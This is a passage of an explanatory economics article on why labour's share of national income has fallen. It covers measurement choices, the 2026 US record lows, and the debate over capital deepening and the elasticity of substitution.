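# Labour's share of national income: why it falls, whether faster growth lowers it, and whether a rising capital share under AI matters

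## What labour's share is and how far it has fallen

Labour's share is the fraction of an economy's income that people receive for working. It includes wages, salaries, benefits, and the part of self-employed people's income that comes from their work rather than from the tools, premises or savings they own. The rest is capital's share, which consists of profits, interest, rent, and the income that covers wear on machines and buildings. In most large economies labour's share has fallen since about 1980, and in the United States it reached the lowest levels on record in 2026.

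Economists disagree about why labour's share has fallen. One hypothesis is that growth itself lowers it, because the owners of capital receive a larger share of income as a country accumulates more machines, buildings and software per worker, or as its technology improves faster. Others blame the automation of particular tasks, competition from imports, firms with the power to raise prices, or the decline of trade unions. AI has made the dispute more pressing, because machines able to do most of the work that people now do could push labour's share far below any level on record. Economists need to know how large the fall is before they can judge between these explanations, and its size depends a good deal on how statisticians measure labour's share.

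For much of the twentieth century, economists thought labour's share was stable. David Ricardo had argued in 1817 that the division of income between labour and capital was the principal problem of political economy. But in 1939 John Maynard Keynes called it "a bit of a miracle" that labour's share in Britain and the United States had stayed roughly where it started through a world war and a depression between the 1910s and the 1930s. In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor included the stable share among the "stylised facts" of economic growth, the broad regularities that a good theory ought to reproduce. As Karabarbounis (2023) recounts in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, this stability became the main evidence either for production functions in which the share stays the same however much capital a country has, or for the assumption that technical progress acts only like an increase in the number of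 workers.

Robert Solow wrote in 1958 that the constancy of labour's share "may be an optical illusion". The economy-wide share is an average over many industries, and averages move less than their parts, so a fairly stable share is weak evidence that anything keeps it stable. Evidence since then has supported Solow's view more than Kaldor's.

### Working out the share from the 2019 accounts

Labour's share is simple to define but harder to calculate, because national accountants do not sort income into labour and capital the way economists do. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced in the country, was 21,521 billion dollars. Employers paid 11,448 billion in compensation, including bonuses, tips, severance pay, exercised stock options and employers' contributions to pensions and social insurance, all of which is clearly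 labour income. Corporate profits (2,470 billion), rent (685 billion) and interest (515 billion) are clearly capital income. Compensation divided by GDP gives 53 per cent, but GDP also includes two items that belong to neither labour nor capital.

The first is taxes on production, such as sales taxes, excise duties and import duties, which came to 1,480 billion after subtracting subsidies. They are part of the price of output, but neither workers nor owners receive them. Karabarbounis divides them between labour and capital in the same proportion as other income, which gives the same labour share as leaving them out. Leaving them out reduces the denominator to 20,041 billion.

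Proprietors' income, 1,554 billion, is harder. This is what sole traders, partners and other owners of unincorporated businesses earn, and it mixes the two kinds of income. Karabarbounis gives the example of an Uber driver. The tax authority observes the driver's receipts less expenses. Part of that sum is a wage for driving, and part is a return on the car, which the driver could have leased to somebody else. No record separates them. The answer for the whole economy therefore depends on an assumption:

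| Assumption about proprietors' income | Calculation (billions of dollars) | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is capital income | 11,448 ÷ 20,041 | 57.1% |
| It divides as other income does | 11,448 ÷ (20,041 − 1,554) | 61.9% |
| All of it is labour income | (11,448 + 1,554) ÷ 20,041 | 64.9% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is nearly eight points, more than most estimates of the whole American decline since the Second World War. A series that keeps to one assumption throughout will not change by that much, but it can still drift if self-employment becomes more or less common. The problem is worse for comparisons between countries. Douglas Gollin drew attention to it in 2002 and proposed adjustments for the self-employed that statisticians still use. *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) describes them: count all mixed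 income as labour's, divide it between labour and capital in the same proportions as in the rest of the economy, or assume that the self-employed earn the same wage as employees.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the official American series, uses the equal-wage method in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), crediting proprietors with the hourly pay of employees in the same sector. In the 2019 example, this means multiplying 57.1 per cent by one plus the ratio of proprietors' hours to employees' hours. If proprietors worked more than 13.6 per cent as many hours as employees, this method would credit them with more pay than their businesses earned in total, and their capital would appear to lose money. Karabarbounis prefers the proportional split because many people accept lower earnings to be their own boss, so equal hourly pay would imply that the self-employed are better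 off than employees. He also sees no reason why a business's technology should change when its owner incorporates it.

Another way to avoid the problem is to look only at corporations, which have no proprietors in the accounting sense and produce 50 to 60 per cent of US GDP. The corporate share is Karabarbounis's other preferred measure, though it has its own flaw, related to tax.

### Pay and output per hour

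Labour's share is also a comparison between pay and productivity. Write W for average hourly pay, H for hours worked, P for the price of output and Y for its quantity. The share is the wage bill divided by the value of output, and the terms rearrange:

labour's share = (W × H) ÷ (P × Y) = (W ÷ P) ÷ (Y ÷ H)

On the right, W ÷ P is real hourly pay in the prices of what firms sell, and Y ÷ H is output per hour, or productivity. Labour's share falls whenever real pay, measured this way, grows more slowly than productivity. Suppose a worker produces goods worth $60 an hour and earns $36, a share of 60 per cent. If output per hour then rises by 10 per cent and real pay by 5 per cent, the worker earns $37.80 out of $66, and the share falls to about 57 per cent even though pay has risen. The equation is an identity, so it doesn't explain why pay lagged, but any theory of the falling share has to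 explain why real pay grew more slowly than productivity.

The formula uses average pay. The economist Jared Bernstein points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (econjared, 2026) that the share could rise because the highest earners were doing better while low earners fell behind. It could also fall because the highest earners were doing worse while low earners gained, so it is an unreliable guide to how middle earners are doing.

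Workers buy consumer goods, whereas the P in the identity covers everything that firms produce, including machinery and exports. The two price indices rise at similar rates in most years, but they diverged during a burst of inflation in the year to the second quarter of 2026. According to BLS's September figures, hourly pay in US businesses outside farming rose 3.7 per cent, the price of output 5.0 per cent and output per hour 2.2 per cent. Hourly pay measured in output prices therefore fell by about 1.2 per cent, and labour's share fell by about 3.4 per cent of its own level, or nearly two percentage points. But an hour's pay bought only 0.1 per cent less in consumer goods, so about a third of the fall in labour's share came from the divergence between the two price indices.

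### The size of the fall

Karabarbounis constructs six versions of the US labour share series from 1929 to 2022. Because the result depends on the start and end years, he estimates each trend in four ways (a straight line, a smoothed curve, and five- and twenty-year moving averages) and takes the median.

| Version of labour's share | Change since 1929, in points | Change since 1946, in points |
|---|---|---|
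| Whole economy, proprietors' income divided proportionally | −3.0 | −6.5 |
| Whole economy, proprietors at employees' wage | −13.0 | −9.3 |
| Without housing | −4.4 | −4.5 |
| Without government | −2.7 | −8.4 |
| With a return on government's capital added | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| Corporations only | −8.2 | −7.2 |
| Pooled estimate | −5.4 | −6.9 |

Every version falls from either starting point, but the figures since 1929 are less reliable. In the proportional series, the share rose through the Depression and the war, so the simple difference between 1929 and 2022 is one point, while the difference between 1946 and 2022 is nine. The equal-wage series moves the other way before 1945, and Karabarbounis suspects that poor data on proprietors' hours are partly responsible. The postwar estimates are closer together and are a better basis for argument. Headlines about labour's share in the United States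 usually rely on the equal-wage method, which yields the steepest decline. The equal-wage series closely tracks the official BLS series, with a correlation of 0.96, and has fallen nearly three points more than the proportional series since 1946.

Karabarbounis finds that falls within industries account for roughly all of the national decline in labour's share, so a move from factories to services with lower labour shares does not explain it. A shift between industries could have had a large effect, since labour receives about 89 per cent of value added (sales less purchased materials and services) in health care and about 34 per cent in mining and oil. But between 1987 and 2021 the share fell in 16 of the 20 US industries he examines, all except agriculture, utilities, arts and entertainment, and a residual group of other services. From the first half of that period to the second, it fell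 by almost 12 percentage points in manufacturing and by 14 in wholesale trade. The falls within industries could still reflect a shift from firms with high labour shares to firms with low ones.

Data for other countries start later. The Penn World Table, a database that makes many countries' accounts comparable, has usable series for 27 countries from 1980 to 2019, covering about half of world GDP. Labour's share fell by 6.7 percentage points in the median country, and by 5.9 points on average when countries are weighted by the size of their economies. Among the 16 largest economies, it fell in 13 (the United States, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan, Korea, China, India, Mexico and Thailand) and rose in Brazil, Britain and Russia.

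Karabarbounis takes the breadth of the decline as evidence of a common cause, since Korea and France, or India and the United States, are unlikely to have seen the same movement for unrelated reasons. He also thinks it counts against measurement explanations, because these countries did not all change the composition of their economies in the same way. The argument is persuasive for the large economies but weaker for the wider sample of 57 countries, which is available from 1995 and covers 85 per cent of world GDP. In that sample the median fall is 2.5 points, and labour's share rose by about a point or more in a quarter of the countries. If there is a common cause, conditions in individual countries can evidently outweigh it.

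### The record lows of 2026

Labour's share in the United States kept falling after 2022. BLS put it at 52.8 per cent of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It had been 53.7 per cent a quarter earlier and 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November speech that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the war and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*).

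The 52.8 per cent that newspapers widely repeated was a provisional figure. BLS builds its series on the national accounts, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the Commerce Department's statistical office, had announced in August that it would publish its annual revision of those accounts on 30 September (BEA, 2026). The September release implies an index of about 93.4 for the second quarter, with 2017 set at 100. By November, the index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) was 94.4 for that same quarter and 93.7 for the third. If the level for 2017 did not change, these correspond to about 53.3 and 53.0 per cent. The revision also reduced the fall over the year to the second quarter from 3.4 per cent to 1.8 per cent, according to FRED. The share was still falling in the third quarter, but single quarters are weak evidence of a sudden collapse.

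A second record came in December, when International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Gross domestic income is the sum of all incomes earned in production, and in principle it equals GDP. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of the economy's income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) also attributes the figure to the Commerce Department. The economy as a whole grew strongly that quarter, with real GDP rising at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, according to the department's own release, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

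The two figures differ in which parts of the economy they cover and what they count as labour income. BLS leaves out government, non-profit institutions, households and farms, and so covers about 76 per cent of GDP. Leaving out households also excludes the rent that statisticians impute to people who live in homes they own. BLS counts an estimate of what proprietors earn for their work as labour income. The Commerce Department ratio covers the whole economy, including housing, and counts only employees' pay, so a self-employed plumber's entire income is treated as non-labour income. Including housing and leaving out proprietors' work both lower the Commerce figure. Including government raises it, because national accountants assume that government earns no profit on its buildings and equipment. Government's value added therefore consists of pay and depreciation, and pay makes up about four-fifths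 of it. Neither ratio removes taxes on production from the denominator, which is one reason why both are well below the 62 per cent in the worked example for 2019.

The Commerce and BLS measures agree more closely on the change in labour's share than on its level. Compensation was about 53 per cent of GDP in 2019, so the Commerce measure has dropped by some three and a half points in seven years. The BLS index implies a drop of about the same size since 2017. The two series differ in coverage and in how they treat the self-employed, so they are unlikely to share a large error, and the recent decline is unlikely to be a quirk of either. Their agreement does not show whether AI contributed to the decline.

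### How much of the fall is accounting

Both series do share the conventions of the national accounts, however, and critics have argued that those conventions produce much of the longer decline.

National income includes the rent tenants pay and an imputed rent for people who own the home they live in. Labour's share of income in the real estate industry is only about 8 per cent, so when rents rise faster than other prices, labour's share of the whole economy can fall even if no employer changes what anyone earns. In 2015 Matthew Rognlie found that capital's share net of depreciation had risen in the large rich economies since 1948, and that the whole increase came from housing. Outside housing, a long fall in capital's share up to the 1970s and a later rise had cancelled out. He also warned that imputed rents may contain large errors.

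In Karabarbounis's American series, excluding housing reduces the fall in labour's share since 1946 from 6.5 percentage points to 4.5, so housing accounts for about 30 per cent of the fall. It does not explain the decline since 1996, because the share excluding housing has fallen slightly faster than the share including it. Whether housing should be excluded is also debatable. Many workers own homes, but many also own shares through their pensions, and nobody proposes removing dividends from capital income for that reason. The series without housing is, however, the right one for measuring how firms divide their revenue.

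Depreciation matters more. GDP is a gross measure, so it includes the income firms need to replace worn-out and obsolete equipment. Nobody can consume that income, so an economist interested in living standards might subtract it. Depreciation was 3,480 billion dollars in 2019, and subtracting it raises labour's share from 62 to about 76 per cent. It also changes the trend, because depreciation has taken a growing part of output in the United States as firms moved from buildings and heavy machinery towards computers and software that last only a few years. Karabarbounis and Neiman calculated both shares for American corporations, where housing plays almost no role. They found that the gross share had fallen by 4.7 percentage points since 1975 and the net share by 2.6, so depreciation accounts for roughly 45 per cent of the fall in the gross share.

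Their results for other countries are quite different. With large economies weighted more heavily, the corporate share fell by 5.4 points gross and 3.7 net, a difference largely due to the United States. For the average country, it fell by 9.2 points gross and 9.8 net, so subtracting depreciation makes the fall slightly larger. The net share declined in 22 of the 24 countries where the gross corporate share declined. In a similar test on the Penn World Table, which applies the same depreciation rates everywhere, the count was 56 of 60.

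Net figures are harder to measure because statisticians can observe wages but have to estimate depreciation. The Bureau of Economic Analysis uses resale prices to infer how fast each of more than a hundred types of asset loses value, then holds most of those rates constant. If it assumes the wrong lifespan for software, the net share will be wrong too. Karabarbounis uses gross shares for this reason, and because replacing capital uses up resources that somebody has to produce. The net share is still the better starting point for asking who can consume what, so the American figure of 2.6 points deserves more attention than it usually gets.

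The most radical correction concerns research and software. Until 2013 the US accounts treated a company's spending on research and development as a running cost, like electricity. Since then they have treated it as investment. Suppose a firm sells goods for 100, buys no materials, and pays 60 to its production staff and 10 to its researchers. Under the old rule its output is 100 and its wage bill is 70, so labour's share is 70 per cent. Under the new rule the firm has also built an asset worth 10, which raises its output to 110. The wage bill is still 70, so labour's share drops to 64 per cent. The extra 10 counts entirely as the owners' income. As firms shift their effort towards research, more income is therefore counted as capital's.

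Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng worked out the consequences for the historical series. *Is the US labour share as constant as we thought?* (Bunker, 2016) summarises their findings. Intellectual property, mainly software and the results of research, grew from 8 per cent of US investment in 1947 to 26 per cent in 2013. Under the revised accounts, the decline in labour's share begins in 1947, decades earlier than economists had supposed, and is twice as large. The growth of intellectual property explains the whole decline, which would disappear if the accounts again treated research and software as running costs.

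This criticism is better read as an account of where the income went, though it looks like the most damaging one. A patent or a piece of software can earn money for its owner for years, just as a machine does, and a firm that hires researchers is giving up profit now for profit later. Karabarbounis defends counting this spending as investment on those grounds. The old accounts left part of what firms produced out of the total, and the constancy that Kaldor saw in labour's share depended partly on that omission. The amount is still uncertain, because firms seldom sell the software they write for themselves and statisticians must value it indirectly. The accounts also assign all of the added value to the owners by convention, and could divide it differently.

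Some economists would go further and remove all investment from income, because households do not consume it. Karabarbounis shows that this is misleading, because the resulting share reflects firms' dividend policy as much as the division of income. In an economy that produces 100, workers receive 60 and firms keep 40, of which they pay 20 in dividends and invest 20. Labour's share is 60 per cent, or 75 per cent without investment. If firms instead pay out 30 and invest 10, the second figure falls to 67 per cent, although production and wages have not changed.

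The remaining correction is for pay that its recipients report as profit. An ordinary American corporation pays tax on its profits, and its shareholders pay tax again on their dividends, so a doctor or consultant who owns one has reason to take the earnings as salary. Changes to the tax code over several decades made it more attractive to organise the business as a partnership or an "S corporation", whose profits pass untaxed to the owners' personal tax returns. The same person doing the same work can then take much of the income as profit. Restricting the series to corporations solves the problem of the Uber driver but not this one, because S corporations are part of the corporate sector.

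Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick studied the effect of these "pass-through" firms. Bernstein reports Zidar and Zwick's latest estimate, that the reclassification explains about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share. Most of the missing labour income is in professional services, finance and health care, where the owners are often also the workers. This part of the decline is an artefact, since no income passed from workers to anyone else. But as Bernstein notes, pass-through income goes mostly to people at the top of the distribution, so ordinary employees see little of it.

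These corrections overlap, so they cannot simply be added together. Software wears out quickly, so the corrections for depreciation and for the treatment of research remove some of the same decline. For American corporations, a rough calculation reduces the gross fall since 1975 from 4.7 points to about one, after subtracting 2.1 points for depreciation and a third of the original fall for owners' pay. This is only an indication, because the estimates cover different years, and Karabarbounis and Neiman's data end in 2012, before the drop of the past decade. But it means that the case for a large American decline, in the sense of income that workers lost and owners could consume, depends heavily on recent years. The corrections do less to weaken the evidence for an international decline. The shift from salaries to profits under American tax law does not affect the figures for Germany or Korea,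 and in the average country the share falls by at least as much after depreciation as before it.

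## When more capital per worker lowers labour's share

Capital per worker rises in nearly every growing economy, including those where labour's share holds steady or goes up. Economists call this rise capital deepening. The fall in labour's share in so many countries suggests a common cause, and capital deepening is a candidate because almost all of them have added machines, buildings and software faster than workers. Owners might then collect a larger share of income because production uses more of what they own.

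*OECD labour share trends* (Del Río and Rebelo, 2025) compared 29 rich countries over periods ending in 2019. Capital per hour of work rose in all 29. Labour's share trended downwards in 17 of them and rose strongly in several others, including Slovakia, the Czech Republic and the Baltic states.

More capital per worker changes the division of income only if capital grows at a different rate from output. Suppose capital per worker doubles from $300,000 to $600,000 while annual output per worker doubles from $100,000 to $200,000. The capital-output ratio, the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output, stays at 3. If each dollar of capital earns the same return as before, capital's share of income also stays the same. The United States has come fairly close to this pattern. Del Río and Rebelo's data imply that American capital per hour of work in 2019 was about 2.25 times its 1970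 level, while the capital-output ratio had risen by only about 7 per cent.

### The elasticity of substitution

When the capital-output ratio rises, the effect on labour's share depends on how easily firms can replace workers with capital. Economists usually measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage rise in capital per worker when wages rise 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital. The cost of capital is what a firm gives up to use a machine or building for a year, including interest, depreciation, taxes and any change in the asset's price.

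Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.6, firms raise capital per worker by about 6 per cent. This is less than the rise in relative wages, so capital's income falls relative to labour's. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms raise capital per worker by about 12.5 per cent, and capital's income rises relative to labour's. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. When it is exactly one, the Cobb-Douglas case, capital per worker rises in proportion to relative wages and the shares stay constant.

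The link to the capital-output ratio comes from a production function with a constant elasticity, the kind that Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, and many other economists use in this debate. Write Y for output, K for the quantity of capital, L for labour and σ for the elasticity. B and A are the efficiency of capital and of labour, and a is a weight between zero and one that reflects how much production relies on capital. To keep the exponents short, let e = (σ − 1) ÷ σ. Then:

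Y = [a × (B × K)^e + (1 − a) × (A × L)^e]^(1/e)

Differentiating with respect to K gives the extra output from one more unit of capital:

extra output = a × B^e × (Y ÷ K)^(1 − e)

A firm in a competitive market keeps adding capital until this extra output just covers the cost of capital. Each unit of capital therefore earns that amount, and total capital income is that amount multiplied by K. Dividing by Y gives capital's share:

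capital share = a × B^e × (K ÷ Y)^((σ − 1)/σ)

As long as a and B don't change, the first two terms are constant, and only the capital-output ratio can change the share. The exponent is negative when the elasticity is below one, zero when it equals one and positive when it is above one. The formula assumes there is no economic profit, which is the revenue left after a firm has covered all its costs, including the cost of capital. It also treats K as a quantity, which changes in proportion to the value of capital only while the price of capital goods is steady relative to other prices.

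Suppose capital's share is 35 per cent and the capital-output ratio rises from 3 to 4, a factor of 1.33. At an elasticity of 0.6, the exponent is −0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about −0.67. Raising 1.33 to that power gives about 0.83, so capital's share falls to 28.9 per cent.

| Elasticity | Capital's share after the rise | Labour's share after the rise | Yearly return on 100 of capital (11.7 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
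| 0.6 | 28.9% | 71.1% | 7.2 |
| 1 | 35.0% | 65.0% | 8.8 |
| 1.25 | 37.1% | 62.9% | 9.3 |

The return on capital falls in every row because capital has become more abundant. With a third more capital per unit of output, capital's share rises only if the return falls by less than a quarter. At an elasticity of 0.6 the return falls by 38 per cent, so capital's share falls. At 1.25 the return falls by 21 per cent, so capital's share rises. If nothing else changes, hourly pay rises in all three rows, by about 25, 17 and 14 per cent.

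In the bottom row, a large rise in the capital-output ratio, of one third, lowers labour's share by only two points. At an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio would have to rise from 3 to more than 7 to produce the 6.9-point fall that Karabarbounis estimates for the United States since 1946. Capital deepening can therefore explain a fall of that size only if the elasticity is well above one, the quantity of capital increases very substantially, or some other cause contributes.

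### The argument from cheaper capital goods

In the best-known version of the capital-deepening argument, Karabarbounis and Neiman argue that capital goods became cheaper relative to consumer goods, so firms used more of them. In their account, capital and labour are gross substitutes, so the extra quantity of capital outweighed its lower cost and labour's share fell.

There is good evidence for the first premise, that capital has become cheaper. According to Karabarbounis and Neiman, the price of capital goods relative to consumer goods fell worldwide by about 2 per cent per decade between 1950 and 1980, and by nearly 10 per cent per decade after that. The relative price fell after 1975 in 44 of the 58 countries with enough data. The usual explanation is progress in computing, though cheaper imports of equipment also helped. In the United States, Karabarbounis reports, the quality-adjusted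 price of computers and electronics fell by 52 per cent between 2001 and 2021, while the price of food rose by 59 per cent and that of education by 75 per cent. Real interest rates and, in several countries, corporate taxes also fell, which reduced the cost of capital further.

The second premise follows from the first unless firms can't substitute at all, so the argument depends on the third. To test it, Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated the elasticity by comparing countries. Labour's share and the price of capital goods both fell worldwide after 1980, but so did many other things, so the global trends alone are weak evidence that one caused the other. For each country with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012, they calculated the long-run trends in labour's share of corporate income and in the relative price of capital goods, then checked whether labour's share fell more where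 that price fell faster.

Their regression includes a constant that absorbs changes common to all countries, so the estimate depends on how countries differed. Labour's share fell most where capital prices fell most, which implies an elasticity above one. If it had fallen by the same amount in every country, regardless of capital prices, the estimate would have been one, and if it had fallen least where prices fell most, the estimate would have been below one. The baseline estimate is 1.25, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.38. Five variants, using other data sources or comparing the same industry across 14 rich countries, range from 1.17 to 1.49.

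The relative price of capital goods has fallen by about 25 per cent worldwide since 1975. If interest and depreciation rates stay the same, the cost of capital falls by 25 per cent too. At an elasticity of 1.25, firms then use about 43 per cent more capital per unit of output. They pay 0.75 times as much for each unit of capital and use 1.43 times as many, so their total payments to capital rise by about 7.5 per cent relative to output. This raises a capital share of 35 per cent to 37.6 per cent and lowers labour's share by 2.6 points. Karabarbounis and Neiman's model also produces a fall of 2.6 points, about half of the 5-point decline they measure in labour's share of corporate income worldwide.

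They checked the estimate in several ways. Allowing for different kinds of worker, some easier to replace than others, gives an average elasticity of 1.26. Allowing for changes in markups, the gap between prices and the cost of producing one more unit, hardly alters the result. A harder problem is that capital may have become more efficient in ways that prices don't capture, and may have done so faster in the countries where capital goods became cheaper faster. Using estimates of each country's productivity growth as a guide, they calculate that the true elasticity would then be about 1.20. This error couldn't make an elasticity below one appear to be above one.

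The finding is more sensitive to how labour's share is measured. When Karabarbounis and Neiman use labour's share of the whole economy's income instead of corporate income, its relationship with capital prices is no longer statistically significant, and they can no longer rule out an elasticity of one. They have good reason to prefer corporate figures, which avoid the problem of self-employed income, but a result that depends on this choice needs support from other evidence. They also generally find no significant increase in the share of income that pays for the use of capital, although their mechanism should have raised it. They explain this by arguing that rising markups reduced both labour's and capital's shares.

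### Why most estimates are lower

The main objection to the argument is that few other researchers find an elasticity above one. Chirinko (2008) reviewed the earlier studies and concluded that the weight of the evidence supported a value between 0.4 and 0.6. At those values, cheaper capital goods would have raised labour's share.

In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies. They found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to report some results and leave out others. An estimate's size should be unrelated to its margin of error, but the imprecise estimates tend to be larger, as would happen if researchers kept looking until they found a positive and statistically significant figure. The uncorrected average of 0.9 leaves room for an elasticity of one or a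 little more, but correcting for the bias lowers it to 0.5. Also giving more weight to studies with better methods lowers it to 0.3, with an upper limit of 0.6.

Choosing the better methods involves judgement, and Gechert and colleagues say two of their preferences matter most. They prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, which tend to produce higher estimates. They also prefer studies that use the condition for how much capital a firm chooses, rather than only the condition for how many workers it hires. Karabarbounis and Neiman do derive their equation from the firm's choice of capital, but their main estimates compare countries. They argue that cross-country comparisons give them decades of variation in the price of capital goods, while many of the older studies relied on year-to-year changes.

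That defence has some force. A firm that has just built a factory can't redesign it when wages go up, but over thirty years it can replace the factory. Chirinko himself emphasised that economists have short-run data but need the long-run elasticity. Karabarbounis adds that wages and the cost of capital are hard to measure from year to year, and that measurement errors push estimates towards zero.

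Karabarbounis also objects to studies that infer the elasticity from differences in wages. Places with high wages tend to have more efficient workers, so these studies may confuse the effects of wages and efficiency. This is a good reason to distrust their estimates, but a weaker argument that the elasticity is high. If wages rise in proportion to workers' efficiency, as he expects, capital per worker will rise in proportion to wages whatever the true elasticity is. The error then biases the estimate towards one, so it could reduce an estimate from a true 1.25 to 1.1, but not to 0.5.

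### From single firms to the whole economy

Karabarbounis's more important reply is that the elasticity for a whole economy can be much higher than for any firm in it. When capital becomes cheaper, existing firms may change their methods very little. But firms that already rely heavily on capital can cut prices and win customers from the rest, and new firms can start with more machines and fewer workers.

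He illustrates this with an industry of two firms, one that produces with labour alone and one that produces with capital alone. Neither firm can substitute one input for the other, so each has an elasticity of substitution of zero. Competition keeps each firm's price equal to its costs, and customers divide their spending between the two products. Labour's share of the industry's income therefore equals the labour-only firm's share of sales.

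Suppose the two products cost the same at first and sell equally well, so labour's share is 50 per cent. Then the cost of capital falls by 25 per cent, and the capital-only firm cuts its price by the same percentage. If the products are close substitutes, so that a 1 per cent difference in price shifts relative quantities by 3 per cent, the labour-only firm's share of sales, and so labour's share of the industry's income, drops to 36 per cent, although neither firm has changed how it produces. If customers are reluctant to switch, so that a 1 per cent difference in price shifts relative quantities by only 0.5 per cent, labour's share rises to about 54 per cent. In this industry the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is the elasticity of customers' demand between the two products.

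The example proves only that the overall elasticity can be high when estimates from individual firms are low. Real firms rarely differ as much as the two in the example, so the actual overall elasticity may not be high. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, measured how much such differences matter in American manufacturing. In an early version, they showed that the overall elasticity is a weighted average of the elasticity within a plant and the elasticity of demand between plants' products. The weight on demand depends on how much plants differ in their use of capital. If all plants used the same mix, cheaper capital would give none of them an advantage, and the weight would be zero. In the two-firm industry, the difference is as large as it can be, so the weight is one.

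Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 within plants and 3 for demand, which are invented but reasonable figures. The overall elasticity would then exceed one only if the weight on demand exceeded 0.2. Using plant data, Oberfield and Raval estimate that the overall elasticity is between 0.5 and 0.7 and has declined slightly since 1970. An earlier version of the paper, Oberfield and Raval (2014), estimated it at about 0.7 and concluded that changes in wages and the cost of capital could not on their own account for the decline in labour's share.

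This is strong evidence against the capital-deepening argument, because it already counts the shift of sales between firms described in the two-firm example. Karabarbounis responds that substitution also happens between industries and between countries, which a study of American manufacturing can't detect. Shoppers may switch from a hand-made product to a different kind of product, or a labour-intensive industry may lose sales to a capital-intensive one abroad. He cites work by Joachim Hubmer, who compared American goods by how much they benefited from cheaper capital and found an elasticity of about 1.4. But if substitution between industries were the main channel, the fall in labour's national share should come largely from income moving towards industries where labour's share is low, and most of the American fall has happened within industries. The elasticity for the whole economy could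 still be somewhat above Oberfield and Raval's range, but the case for a figure above one is weaker than the case for a figure below it.

### A low elasticity and more efficient labour

If the elasticity is below one, labour's share can still fall while capital per worker rises. This happens when labour-augmenting technical progress, which acts like an increase in the number of workers, outpaces the growth of capital per worker. Suppose capital per worker rises by 50 per cent while each worker becomes twice as efficient. Capital per unit of effective labour then falls by a quarter. Because capital and labour are gross complements, this relative scarcity of capital raises its share of income and lowers labour's.

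Bom and Erauskin (2021), in *Productive government investment and the labor share*, say this explanation fits the evidence on the elasticity better than the one based on cheaper capital goods, and cite Robert Lawrence among its proponents. Del Río and Rebelo have tested it most widely, in 29 countries. For each country, they estimated the production function together with the conditions for hiring workers and using capital, which gave them the elasticity and the growth rates of labour's and capital's efficiency. The elasticity was below one in every country, ranging from about 0.16 in Poland to 0.99 in Greece. The average was about 0.5, and the American figure was between 0.70 and 0.76.

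They then divided the change in each country's labour share into three parts: the effect of more capital per worker, the effect of labour's efficiency growing faster than capital's, and a remainder that covers markups and other gaps between pay and what workers add to output. On average, more capital per worker raised labour's share, the faster growth in labour's efficiency lowered it by about a fifth more than that, and the remainder was close to zero.

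In the United States, capital per hour grew by about 1.6 per cent a year between 1970 and 2019. Converted to annual rates, Del Río and Rebelo's estimates imply that labour's efficiency grew by about 2.2 per cent a year while capital's efficiency fell by about 1.2 per cent. The gap between labour's and capital's efficiency therefore widened about twice as fast as capital per hour grew. With these figures, the model reproduces most of the fall in labour's share in America. It also fits Britain, Australia and Spain well, but it fits France badly and Germany hardly at all. In France and Germany the remainder accounts for much of the change in labour's share, so the near-zero average reflects large positive and negative effects that offset each other.

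The fall in capital's efficiency is the part of this explanation that most needs defending. Without it, labour-augmenting progress wouldn't lower labour's share for long. Scarce capital earns a higher return, so firms invest until the return matches the cost of capital again, and the shares go back to their earlier levels. This is why the formula for labour's share that Karabarbounis uses includes neither wages nor labour's efficiency. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, labour's share falls lastingly only if capital becomes less efficient or more expensive, or if some other force, such as automation or higher markups, lowers it.

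Del Río and Rebelo suggest several reasons why machines might have become less efficient even during a revolution in computing, including investment in the wrong places, a shortage of workers with the right skills, and poor infrastructure. Roads, ports and power grids make private capital more productive, and many rich countries have cut public investment over the past few decades. In data from 79 countries between 1970 and 2017, Bom and Erauskin found that labour's share in rich countries tended to be higher when public investment was higher, but they found no such link in developing countries. The result for rich countries is consistent with a low elasticity and a decline in capital's efficiency, but it doesn't establish how large the decline was.

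Some of the measured fall in capital's efficiency may also come from the method. Del Río and Rebelo calculate the return on capital as whatever income is left after paying workers, so they count any economic profit as part of that return when they estimate the elasticity. They convert investment into real terms using the price of output instead of the price of capital goods. If a firm spends the same sum on computers that are twice as powerful, their measure of the capital stock grows by the same amount, and the extra power counts as an improvement in capital's efficiency. Their study is therefore not a direct test of the effect of cheaper capital goods. But using the price of output should have made capital's efficiency rise, which makes the fall they found more puzzling.

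The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe the efficiency of capital directly. An elasticity above one with rising efficiency can produce exactly the same decline in labour's share as an elasticity below one with falling efficiency. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez showed in 1978 that data on output, capital, labour and their prices can't separate these two cases without further assumptions. Karabarbounis finds falling efficiency implausible and prefers explanations based on the cost of capital, most of which economists can measure.

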